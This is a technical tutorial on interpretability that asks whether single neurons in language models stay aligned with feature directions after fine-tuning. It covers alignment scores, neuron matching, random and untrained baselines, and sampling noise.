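# Do single neurons stay aligned with a feature when a neural network is fine-tuned?

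## Neurons, feature directions and alignment scores

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers often describe a single neuron by one property of the input, called a feature, so one neuron becomes the "dog" neuron and another the neuron for positive sentiment. Such a description comes from one version of a network, and developers usually change a network after first training it. For example, they take a language model, which has learned to predict the next word of a text, and train it further to answer questions as a chat assistant. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it starts from the weights, the numbers that the network has already learned. Does a neuron that matched a feature before fine-tuning still match it afterwards?

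Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, examined neuron 1,442 in layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. The neuron's weights correspond most strongly to the word "dog", and also to "puppy" and to words for dog in other languages. When Davies held the neuron's output at large positive values, the model continued "My favourite animal is" with "dog" at a probability above 0.9. Large negative values reduced that probability to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the model, the neuron's top word is still "dog". Whether that makes it the same dog neuron depends on the measure used, because the usual measures can give conflicting results for the same neuron.

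### Two kinds of unit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for each token, passes a list of numbers (a vector) from layer to layer, called the residual stream. Attention blocks carry information between tokens, while feed-forward blocks, or multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), process each token on its own. Every block adds its output to the stream, so the vector after a given layer is the sum of the token's input embedding and all block outputs up to that point (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 entries, called residual coordinates.

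An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. For GPT-2, an older and simpler model, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give its activation as

a = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the residual vector after a normalisation step, w is the neuron's incoming weight vector, b is a constant and σ is a nonlinear function that leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and flattens negative ones towards zero. The block multiplies a by the neuron's outgoing weight vector and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP neuron thus has its own incoming weights, outgoing weights and nonlinearity. A residual coordinate has none of these and is only a slot that many blocks add to. "Unit" here covers both.

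Llama and other recent models use gated neurons, which have two incoming weight vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation as

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is close to zero for strongly negative arguments and close to the argument itself for large positive ones. Anyone who compares "the incoming weights" with something therefore has to say which vector is meant. Davies used w_in, the up-projection weights. The choice has consequences, since Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two incoming vectors are almost perpendicular although both seem to represent the same concept. The sign needs care as well. Reversing w_in and the outgoing vector together leaves the neuron's effect on the network unchanged, so a negative match with w_in can be as good as a positive one.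 Davies also found a "California" neuron, number 313 of layer 32, and had to hold its output at a strongly negative value to make the model answer "California".

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is about dogs". A feature direction is a vector in activation space along which activity changes depending on whether the feature is present. Researchers use several methods to find these directions, and the methods give different results.

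The simplest way to find a feature direction is to take a difference of means. This is the mean activation vector at one layer for texts with the feature (μ₁) minus the mean for texts without it (μ₀): v = μ₁ − μ₀. Du, Li and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction this way in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), using true and false statements such as sentences that place a city in a country.

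A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the feature from a weighted sum of the activations, and its weight vector is the direction. Sadeghi and Becker explain why this direction can differ from the difference of means. If the activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best classifier has the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which gives little weight to coordinates that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the feature. Suppose the feature raises two independent coordinates by 1 each, and that within each group the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 9. The difference of means is (1, 1), but the best probe is proportional to (1, 1/9), which is 39 degrees away and depends mostly on the first coordinate. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, they found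 that the best directions for steering the model's behaviour lay at the best probes or past them, toward the difference of means.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the form

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

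where each dᵢ is a feature direction of length one and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature, zero for most features on any given input. From a layer of 512 neurons they extracted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 such directions. A person or another model then has to inspect the inputs on which a direction is active and decide what to call it.

Bricken and colleagues used SAEs because many neurons can't be described in one word. One neuron in their small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several apparently unrelated features. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own combination of neurons, so the features' directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long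 as features are sparse, since few are present at once. Researchers disagree about how much polysemanticity is due to superposition, but if superposition is widespread, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Three alignment scores

An alignment score measures how closely a unit matches a feature direction or a feature label. (This is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) Researchers mostly use three such scores.

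**The weight cosine** compares the neuron's incoming weights w with a feature direction d in the residual stream:

cos(w, d) = (w · d) / (‖w‖ ‖d‖)

The alignment score runs from −1 to 1 and can be computed without input texts once d is known. It applies only to MLP neurons, because a residual coordinate has no incoming weights. Davies's method is related. It takes as its direction the vector that the model's last layer uses to identify a word, and it passes the neuron's weights through that layer as if they were an activation.

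**The label correlation** compares what the unit does with what the texts contain. Take n inputs, with aₖ the unit's activation on input k and cₖ the label, 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not:

ρ = (1/n) Σₖ (aₖ − μₐ)(cₖ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways to score a neuron against a label. They corrupted the labels, in one test by deleting a random half of the positive ones and in another by adding extra ones, and checked whether the score fell as it should. Correlation passed, and so did four other metrics. Several popular ones failed, among them the mean activation difference, which is the unit's average activation with the feature minus its average without.

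Even a metric that passes can give a wrong label a high score. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a "pets" neuron and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so its correlation is 1 with the label "pet" and 0.71 with "dog". A researcher who tested only "dog" might well accept that label. The choice of inputs matters too. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron in an image classifier that activates most strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dog-like animals. In that network, the 100 images that activate a neuron most, out of 50,000, account on average for only 1.5 percent of its effect on the output. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", and fit the weights over the whole range of activation.

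**The coordinate share** asks how much of a feature direction v lies on unit i:

sᵢ = |vᵢ| / ‖v‖

The share equals 1 when the direction runs along that unit's axis, and the squares of the shares add up to 1 over all units. A direction spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates gives each one a share of 1/64, or about 0.016. The share can be computed for residual coordinates or MLP neurons, but v must be a direction in the space of those units. For the dog neuron, that is the space of the 14,336 activations in its layer. The weight cosine instead uses a dog direction in the space of the 4,096 residual coordinates. These are different vectors, so anyone who reports an alignment with "the dog direction" has to specify which one they used.

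Share and correlation have a simple link when v is a difference of means. The entry vᵢ is then exactly the mean activation difference that failed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. If a fraction p of the inputs has the feature, the correlation of unit i with the label is

ρᵢ = √(p(1 − p)) · vᵢ / σᵢ

where σᵢ is the unit's standard deviation over all inputs. A unit with very large swings can therefore hold most of a direction while following the label only loosely.

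### Two neurons that trade places

A toy network shows how much the scores can differ. Its residual stream has three coordinates. The first is 1 in texts about dogs and 0 otherwise, the second is 4 in questions and 0 otherwise, and the third is 0 in all four texts used here. The texts are one with neither property, a statement about dogs, a question about something else, and a question about dogs. The mean for the dog texts minus the mean for the rest is d = (1, 0, 0). The network's two neurons have no constant term and pass positive values on unchanged.

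| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | (4, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 7) |
| Activations on the four texts | 0, 4, 12, 16 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Weight cosine with d | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Correlation with the label "dog" | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Share of the dog direction among the two neurons | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Neuron A's weights align better with the feature direction, and it accounts for nearly all of that direction, but questions activate it much more strongly than dogs do. Neuron B detects dogs perfectly on these texts. Its cosine is low because most of its weight lies on the third coordinate, which never varies here, and its share is low because its activations are small. On other texts, where that coordinate varies, neuron B might detect something else entirely, and the correlation measured here would not reveal this.

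The result also depends partly on the units of measurement. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before taking the difference of means changes the shares to 0.30 for A and 0.95 for B, which reverses the ranking. This is a practical problem because real residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared directions between versions of a model and found that cosines on unscaled activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within a single pair of models, depending on the prompts used. Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the original model's standard deviations and did not interpret the unscaled cosines.

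The cosine can be corrected too, by weighting each direction by how much the inputs vary along it. In the toy network, this changes A's cosine from 0.80 to 0.32 and B's from 0.14 to 1.00, the same values as the correlations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues for using this covariance-weighted cosine to compare probes. Azizian and colleagues had found that the plain cosine between two truthfulness probes correlated only moderately (r = 0.59) with how well a probe for one task worked on another. The weighted version predicted this transfer almost perfectly.

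### Scores on two versions of a network

After fine-tuning there are two networks, and a researcher has to decide what to compare the unit with in the second. Write w₀ and d₀ for the neuron's weights and the feature direction in the original network, and w₁ and d₁ for the same quantities in the fine-tuned one. The starting score is cos(w₀, d₀). One can hold the target fixed and compute cos(w₁, d₀), or re-estimate it from the fine-tuned network's own activations and compute cos(w₁, d₁). Four things may have happened:

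| | Direction stayed | Direction moved |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit stayed** | Neither score changes | The fixed-target score stays the same; the re-estimated score changes |
| **Unit moved** | Both scores change by the same amount | The fixed-target score registers the unit's move alone; the re-estimated score registers the net effect, which can be zero |

When fine-tuning moves both the neuron's weights and the feature direction, the fixed-target score can be misleadingly high or low. Suppose the weights start 30 degrees from the dog direction, a cosine of 0.87, and fine-tuning rotates both by 30 degrees the same way in their shared plane. The angle between them is unchanged, so the re-estimated score is still 0.87. The fixed-target score rises to 1.00 if the rotation carries the weights towards the old dog direction, and falls to 0.50 if it carries them away. The re-estimated score can't distinguish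 this case from one in which nothing moved, because it stays at 0.87 in both.

Reporting both removes most of the ambiguity, because the total change splits into two parts:

cos(w₁, d₁) − cos(w₀, d₀) = [cos(w₁, d₀) − cos(w₀, d₀)] + [cos(w₁, d₁) − cos(w₁, d₀)]

The first bracket is the part due to the unit, and the second is the part due to the direction. Which total matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who built a monitor on the original network and wants to keep using it needs the fixed target. A researcher who wants to call neuron 1,442 a dog neuron in the chat model needs the re-estimated target, because the old direction may no longer be how that model represents dogs.

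Published comparisons include feature directions that stay similar after fine-tuning and others that change. Du and colleagues found that the truthfulness direction of Llama 3.1 8B stays highly similar after post-training. A probe from the original model correctly classified 95.9 percent of statements about cities when applied to the Instruct model's activations, against 94.7 percent for a probe made from the Instruct model itself. The direction for refusing harmful requests transferred poorly. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction from its activations cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 98 percent to 1 percent, while removing the original model's refusal direction only cut it to 95 percent. We would therefore learn little about refusal in the Instruct model from a neuron that still aligned perfectly with the original model's refusal direction.

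Whether alignment appears to survive fine-tuning can depend on the choice of target, even for a single pair of networks. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four original models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned chat model and a "distilled" model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger one. On the main test set, the probes' AUC, the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The re-estimated direction from harmless to harmful prompts, however, turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Both can be true because a probe's score depends only on movement along its own weight vector, so perpendicular changes do not affect it. A large rotation of the feature direction therefore does not by itself show that a single neuron has stopped tracking the feature. But if the neuron's weights had pointed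 exactly along the old direction and did not change, a turn of 35 degrees would lower their cosine with the re-estimated direction from 1 to 0.82.

The other two scores fit the scheme less neatly. For the label correlation, the target is a human judgement about the text, which fine-tuning cannot alter, so there is nothing to re-estimate. The correlation can still change when the neuron's own weights do not, because fine-tuning can change earlier layers and therefore the vector x that the neuron receives. A study that reports that a unit moved should therefore state whether its weights or its responses changed. For the coordinate share, the unit is an axis, which cannot move, so the share can show an effect of fine-tuning only if v is re-estimated.

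### Why neuron 1,442 is still neuron 1,442

All these comparisons require finding the same neuron in both networks, which is easy after fine-tuning because the neuron keeps its position. Neuron 1,442 of layer 26, for example, is row 1,442 in each of the two matrices that hold the layer's incoming weights and column 1,442 in the matrix that holds its outgoing weights. Each training step makes small changes to these weights but never swaps one row for another, so the neuron at that position in the chat model is the original model's neuron with updated weights. What it responds to may have changed completely, and the alignment scores measure that change.

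The same reasoning holds within one long training run. OpenCoder-1.5B is a language model for program code with 24 layers of 6,144 MLP neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) treats all 147,456 of these neurons as one common space for comparing checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) uses those profiles to identify which neurons carry a given piece of Python grammar at each of 59 checkpoints. It counts as carriers the 5 percent of neurons (7,373) with the largest entries for that piece of grammar, and it can compare these sets across checkpoints by the neurons' index numbers alone.

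A network retrained from scratch has no such common history. It starts from new random weights, so nothing ties neuron 1,442 in one run to neuron 1,442 in another. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because a feed-forward block sums their contributions. Shuffling the neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. (Residual coordinates can also be shuffled, but only if the same shuffle is applied throughout the network.) Two runs could even produce networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons, with the dog neuron at number 1,442 in one and 9,003 in the other. Comparing them by neuron number would make the dog neuron appear to have vanished.

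Researchers therefore match neurons before they compare retrained networks. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues matched units across four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded every unit's activations on the same images and correlated each unit of one network with each unit in the same layer of another. They first paired each unit with its most correlated counterpart, which allowed several units to share a partner. They also used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. In the first layer, the best correlations were near 1 and the worst near 0.3 when units could share partners. Where the two methods chose different partners, the one-to-one correlation was often much lower. Li and colleagues suggest that this could happen if one network uses six units for faces and the other uses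 five, because the sixth unit would have to take a nearly unrelated partner.

Other papers match units by their weights. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector and pairs the units whose vectors are closest. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) uses both weight matching and activation matching. Solving the matching problem exactly is computationally infeasible for deep networks, so *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) uses a layer-by-layer approximation.

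Matching always returns the best of thousands of candidates, even if none is a good partner. The resulting correlation is therefore higher than it would be for a pair chosen in advance, and if a partner was picked for its response to dogs, that response is not evidence of stability. Good partners are also rare in language models. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts over 100 million tokens and subtracted the correlation that a randomly rotated layer would give. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an average excess correlation above 0.5. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) combines the two kinds of comparison. It uses correlations to find counterparts between five separately trained GPT-2 models, then checks within each training run whether the neurons that have counterparts at 100,000 steps still have them at 200,000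 and 300,000.

The same problem arises for feature directions in separately trained networks. Sadeghi and Becker could not use a direction from Llama directly in Qwen or Gemma, because the models have different coordinates and even different numbers of them. They first had to fit a linear map between the two activation spaces on neutral text. A fixed target d₀ is meaningful after fine-tuning because the network keeps its coordinate system. After retraining, d₀ needs such a map, and errors in the map affect the score.

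## Random directions and other baselines

An alignment score means little without knowing how high an unrelated unit would score. Suppose a neuron's weight cosine with the dog direction is 0.07, an angle of 86 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors usually lie even closer to a right angle, so this small cosine may still indicate a match. Researchers therefore compare the score with a baseline. They replace the unit, the feature direction or the labels with something that has no special connection to the feature, and measure the distribution of scores. The simplest replacement is a random direction.

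### Cosines with a random direction

Take a feature direction of length one in d dimensions, and a random vector r, also of length one, that is equally likely to point anywhere. Turning the coordinate system does not change angles, so we can let the first axis run along the feature direction. The cosine between the two vectors is then simply r₁, the first coordinate of r. Its mean is 0, because r and −r are equally likely. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so the average of r₁² is 1/d. The cosine therefore has

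mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

This holds exactly in any number of dimensions. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) also shows that the probability density of the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In two dimensions every angle is equally likely, but as d grows, the higher power makes angles far from 90 degrees increasingly unlikely. After rescaling, the distribution is already very close to normal at d = 5.

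According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's 8B model has d = 4,096, so the standard deviation of random cosines is 1/64, or 0.0156. About 95 percent of them lie between −0.031 and 0.031. A cosine of 0.07 is 4.5 standard deviations from zero, and a random cosine is at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 7 times in a million. If a researcher had chosen neuron 1,442 before looking at any scores, 0.07 would be strong evidence against a random match.

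The other two alignment scores have similar baselines. The coordinates of a random direction are its cosines with the axes, so a typical coordinate share is also 1/√d. That is 0.0156 for a residual coordinate and 0.0084 for one of 14,336 MLP neurons, so the same share is more surprising for a neuron than for a residual coordinate. A label correlation is also a cosine, between the activations and the labels after subtracting the mean from each. For an unrelated unit, the correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of texts, regardless of the network's width. With 1,000 texts it is 0.032, and with 200 texts it is 0.071.

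### The best of many neurons

Researchers rarely settle on a neuron in advance. They usually score every neuron in a layer and report the highest, which changes the calculation. If a random neuron exceeds the score t with probability p(t), the chance that at least one of N independent neurons exceeds it is

1 − (1 − p(t))^N.

For t = 0.07, a neuron chosen beforehand has a 7-in-a-million chance of matching. The probability that at least one of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer matches is about 0.10.

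How high should we expect the best score to be? Roughly, it lies where the expected number of neurons above it falls to one, so that N · p(t) = 1. Beyond z standard deviations, the tail of a normal distribution shrinks in proportion to e^(−z²/2)/z. If we ignore the division by z, we get z = √(2 ln N), and a best cosine of about √(2 ln N / d). Keeping it adds a correction:

best |cos| ≈ √((2 ln N − ln ln N) / d)

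For absolute cosines, the remaining constants almost cancel on average. With d = 4,096 and N = 14,336, the uncorrected formula gives 0.068 and the corrected one gives 0.064. Cai and colleagues prove a related result for the closest pair among n random vectors. Their formula replaces the terms above with 4 ln n − ln ln n, because n vectors form about n²/2 pairs.

The expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of candidates:

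| Search | Comparisons | Best random absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, one neuron chosen beforehand | 1 | 0.012 on average |
| One direction, one layer | 14,336 | 0.064 |
| One direction, all 32 layers | 458,752 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 directions, one layer | 14.3 million | 0.086 |

To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5 percent, a researcher needs a cosine of about 0.073 when searching one layer and 0.083 when searching the whole model. A real dog neuron would hopefully score much higher. Correcting for the number of comparisons mainly matters for weak matches, since cosines of 0.06 and 0.08 would otherwise both look significant.

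The problem is worse for label correlations, because the number of texts is often much smaller than 4,096. The best of 14,336 unrelated neurons reaches a correlation of about 0.13 with 1,000 texts, and about 0.28 with 200. Statisticians have studied this problem in genetics and other fields with many more variables than observations. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution of the highest correlation that a single variable, or a combination of several, can reach by chance, and uses it as a benchmark. In one of its examples, a model that selected 25 gene probes had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. That figure should be compared with the best correlation that 25 selected probes could reach on unrelated data, which can be far above zero. A claim that some set of 25 neurons jointly encodes dogs needs the same kind of comparison. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries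 in High Dimensions* (2015) extends this benchmark to generalised linear models, which include classifiers for yes-or-no labels, because a plain correlation does not measure their fit well.

The formula assumes that the neurons' weights are independent and equally likely to point in any direction. Real neurons violate both assumptions. If many neurons have similar weights, there are fewer independent chances of a high score, so the formula overstates the best random score. If the weights favour certain directions, the formula can greatly understate that score.

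### What different baselines keep fixed

A random direction matches the network only in its number of dimensions. Other baselines keep more of the network's structure, so beating them supports different conclusions.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random directions | The number of dimensions | The match is closer than between vectors that could point anywhere |
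| Directions matched to the activations' covariance | Also, how strongly activations vary in each direction | The match does not merely come from both vectors lying where activations vary most |
| Random rotation of all axes together | All distances between data points, and the number of axes to choose from | The network's own axes matter |
| Randomly chosen other neurons | The layer, the nonlinearity, the usual size and sparsity of activations | This neuron stands out from the others |
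| Shuffled feature labels | All activations, and the number of positive labels | The unit responds to something that differs between the labelled groups |
| Untrained network | The architecture, the input texts and the scoring method | Training contributed to the match |

A neuron that beats one of these baselines may not beat the others. For example, it could easily beat shuffled labels and still score no higher than neurons in an untrained network.

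**Isotropic directions**, which are equally likely to point anywhere, are a weak baseline because a transformer's activations vary far more along some directions than others. A difference of means often lies largely along these high-variance directions, and so may the vector it is compared with. Two vectors that lie mostly along the same few directions tend to have a large cosine similarity even if they have nothing else in common.

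To see how much this matters, suppose that 40 of 4,096 coordinates have a variance of 100 and the rest a variance of 1. Draw two vectors independently from a normal distribution with these variances, λ₁ to λ_d. The standard deviation of their cosine is approximately

√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) / Σᵢ λᵢ

which comes to 0.079, as if the space had only about 160 dimensions. A cosine of 0.07 is now less than one standard deviation from zero, and the best of 14,336 such vectors would reach about 0.3.

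**Covariance-matched directions** address this by giving the random vectors the same variances and correlations as the real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, show how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. They pushed an activation in GPT-2's residual stream along some direction and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, rather than measuring alignment. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it changed the output far more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic random direction, which looked like a pathological flaw in SAEs. Compared with covariance-matched directions, the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusual. In layer 6 the two effects were nearly the same, although the comparison varied considerably between layers.

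The same experiments also tested SAE feature directions, which are even closer to our question. Pushing along any type of SAE feature direction changed the output more than pushing along isotropic random directions. Compared with the covariance-matched baseline, some SAEs' features had larger effects and others had smaller ones. So for some SAEs, whether feature directions mattered more than random ones depended on the baseline.

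Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier covariance-matched baseline, which pushed the original activation x towards a random activation x′. The direction x′ − x contains −x, so the push partly erased the original activation, and this alone made its effect larger. They replaced it with the difference between two random activations unrelated to x. The difference between two real activations gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the covariance captures most of what matters for this test. It does not capture everything, since *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features with realistic statistics and found that GPT-2 lacked the flat response around them that it shows around real activations.

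Matching the covariance can also make a baseline too strict. If dogs account for much of the variance in a network's activations, covariance-matched directions will often point partly towards the dog direction. A neuron's failure to beat them would then be only weak evidence that it isn't a dog neuron. When the unit's score is a weight cosine, it may make more sense to match the covariance of the layer's weight vectors, which can differ from that of the activations.

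**Random rotations** test whether the network's own axes are special. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) apply one random rotation to all the residual activations of a layer. Each new axis is a mixture of all the old ones, but the distances between data points stay the same. They search the original axes for the one that correlates best with a target, such as the label "well-formed sentence", and do the same for the rotated axes. Both sets have the same number of axes, so both searches benefit equally from picking the best of many, and no formula for the maximum is needed. In trained models, the best original axis correlates slightly better with the target than the best rotated axis.

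They also search for the rotation that gives the highest possible score. With this upper bound, one can tell where the original axes fall between a random choice and the best possible one. Uneven activations can easily distort such tests. The first token of a sentence often had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which inflated the results until de Varda and colleagues excluded it.

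For a weight cosine, one has to rotate only one side, since rotating both the weights and the feature direction leaves the cosine unchanged. Rotating all of a layer's weight vectors by Q is the same as rotating the feature direction the opposite way:

(Qw) · d = w · (Qᵀd)

The baseline is therefore equivalent to comparing the real neurons with random feature directions. It preserves the similarities between neurons, so the maximum is correct even if many neurons are near-copies. Beating a rotation of the activations is less impressive for MLP neurons than for residual coordinates. As de Varda and colleagues point out, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special by construction.

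**Other neurons** from the same layer are the natural comparison for the claim that one neuron is the dog neuron, because they share its nonlinearity and typical pattern of activity, which random mixtures of neurons do not. Sets of neurons can be compared in the same way. *Representational drift in a code model* tests whether the neurons that respond most to a piece of Python grammar affect the model's predictions. It compares the damage from removing them with the damage from removing the same number of random neurons. At the end of training, removing the selected neurons did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets for 8 of the 16 pieces of grammar tested. The comparison uses ranks because a few random sets do much more damage than the others, which would make a standard deviation misleading.

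**Shuffling the labels** randomly among texts leaves the activations unchanged, including odd properties that the 1/√(n − 1) formula handles badly in the tails, such as a neuron being silent on most texts and very active on a few. It also gives a simple way to correct for searching many neurons for the best one. After each shuffle, one computes the correlation for all 14,336 neurons and keeps the highest. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a distribution of best scores that accounts for correlations between neurons. The labels have to be shuffled by text rather than by token, because tokens from the same text aren't independent.

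*Calibrated concept profiles* interprets the neurons in a profile only if the profile passes a test against shuffled labels. The profile for a piece of grammar compares prompts where a word such as "for" has its grammatical function with prompts where the same word appears elsewhere, for example inside a comment. For all 31 pieces of grammar tested this way, the real profile was at least 7.2 times as large as the 95th percentile of the profiles from shuffled labels.

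Passing this test shows that neurons respond to some difference between the two groups, which may not be the intended one. If the dog texts in a dataset are shorter than the others, a neuron that responds to length will pass the test for "dog". In the Python study, "for" and "with" statements both passed the shuffling test, but the prompts with real "for" and "with" statements also contained a different mix of other statements than the comparison prompts. Correcting for this changed the "for" profile by about 3 times the difference between two independently drawn sets of prompts, and the "with" profile by 5.5 times that difference.

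**An untrained network** has the same architecture but random weights. Comparing it with the trained network shows how much of a score comes from the inputs and the measuring method, which can be a lot. *Calibrated concept profiles* also trained linear probes on activations from an untrained copy of OpenCoder-1.5B to distinguish the two groups of prompts. Probes on the MLP neurons had a median accuracy of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An accuracy of 80 percent would therefore not be evidence that the model had learned Python grammar, although probes on the trained model's residual stream reached 99.8 percent or more. The untrained network's neuron profiles were also quite repeatable, with a cosine of about 0.71 between profiles from two separate sets of prompts, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 in the trained network.

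Some effects are absent in untrained networks. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) studied small networks that compress and reconstruct images. The method rotates a narrow cone through activation space and counts the activation vectors inside it. In the trained network, the count rose whenever the cone passed a direction singled out by the activation function, but in the untrained network it stayed very low throughout. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of untrained Pythia language models and found that the original axes matched each other only 0.003 better than rotated ones, a statistically insignificant difference.

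### Interpretability scores of random transformers

The untrained baseline is especially important when the feature direction comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. To score a feature, they had a language model explain the texts that activate it, then had a language model use the explanation to try to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

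One random model was the original network before training. Weights change in size during training, so comparing the trained network with this one mixes that change with everything else the network learns. Another model controlled for weight size by replacing each trained weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. A third randomised all weights except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output.

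In many settings, the SAEs on random models got interpretability scores similar to those on trained models. They also reconstructed the activations about equally well. These models' interpretability scores were much closer to each other than to those of a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time it appeared, which scored only slightly above chance.

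The control suggests an explanation. In an ordinary transformer, even one with random weights, the word "dog" enters as the same vector every time. Since the residual stream carries this vector forward, there can be a direction in later layers that tracks the word. The mathematics of a single random layer shows why the structure survives. Suppose an input x is a sparse combination z of feature directions, the columns of a matrix D. After multiplication by random weights W,

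Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

so the output is the same sparse combination of new directions, and an SAE can find them. Heap and colleagues also present toy experiments in which random networks with a nonlinearity make data look even sparser. They leave open which of these effects explains the results for transformers.

Training made a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. An SAE feature with a good score and the label "dog" might therefore represent the idea of dogs or only detect the token "dog", and we cannot determine which from a neuron's high cosine similarity with that feature's direction.

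This finding depends on model size. Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one quite well. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because rare words also tend to have distinct meanings, so sparse structure in the input is already meaningful. They claim that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have captured something the model learned in training, though they do not claim that SAEs capture nothing of the kind.

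SAEs also perform surprisingly well when part of them is random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which a random part stays frozen during training. Concept predictions from the five most useful features were only 3 to 8 percent worse with the partly random SAEs. A version whose feature directions could move slightly from their random starting points reconstructed activations about as well as fully trained SAEs, and sometimes better. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the individual directions in an SAE are the ones the network uses. Studies that measure a neuron's alignment with an SAE direction should also check that the direction differs from what a random network or a partly random SAE would provide.

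### Selection and sampling noise

Most alignment scores come from a limited number of texts, so they contain sampling noise. Write a neuron's measured score as m = t + e, where t is the score it would get with unlimited texts and e is noise. Suppose that across neurons both are normally distributed around zero, with variances τ² and s². A neuron with a measured score m then has an expected true score of

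E[t | m] = R · m, where R = τ² / (τ² + s²).

R is always less than 1 when there is noise, so high measured scores overstate true ones on average. A neuron reaches the top of the list partly because it matches the feature well and partly because the texts used happened to raise its score. The chance part doesn't carry over to new texts, so the neuron's score tends to be lower on them.

For example, measuring label correlations on 400 texts gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true correlations also have a standard deviation of 0.05, R is 0.5. The highest measured correlation among 14,336 neurons will then be about 0.28, and the same neuron will score about 0.14 on average on new texts. If the second measurement comes after fine-tuning that changed nothing, a researcher could easily mistake this drop for a loss of alignment. With the same texts both times, the unchanged neuron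 would score 0.28 twice, but both scores would overstate its true correlation.

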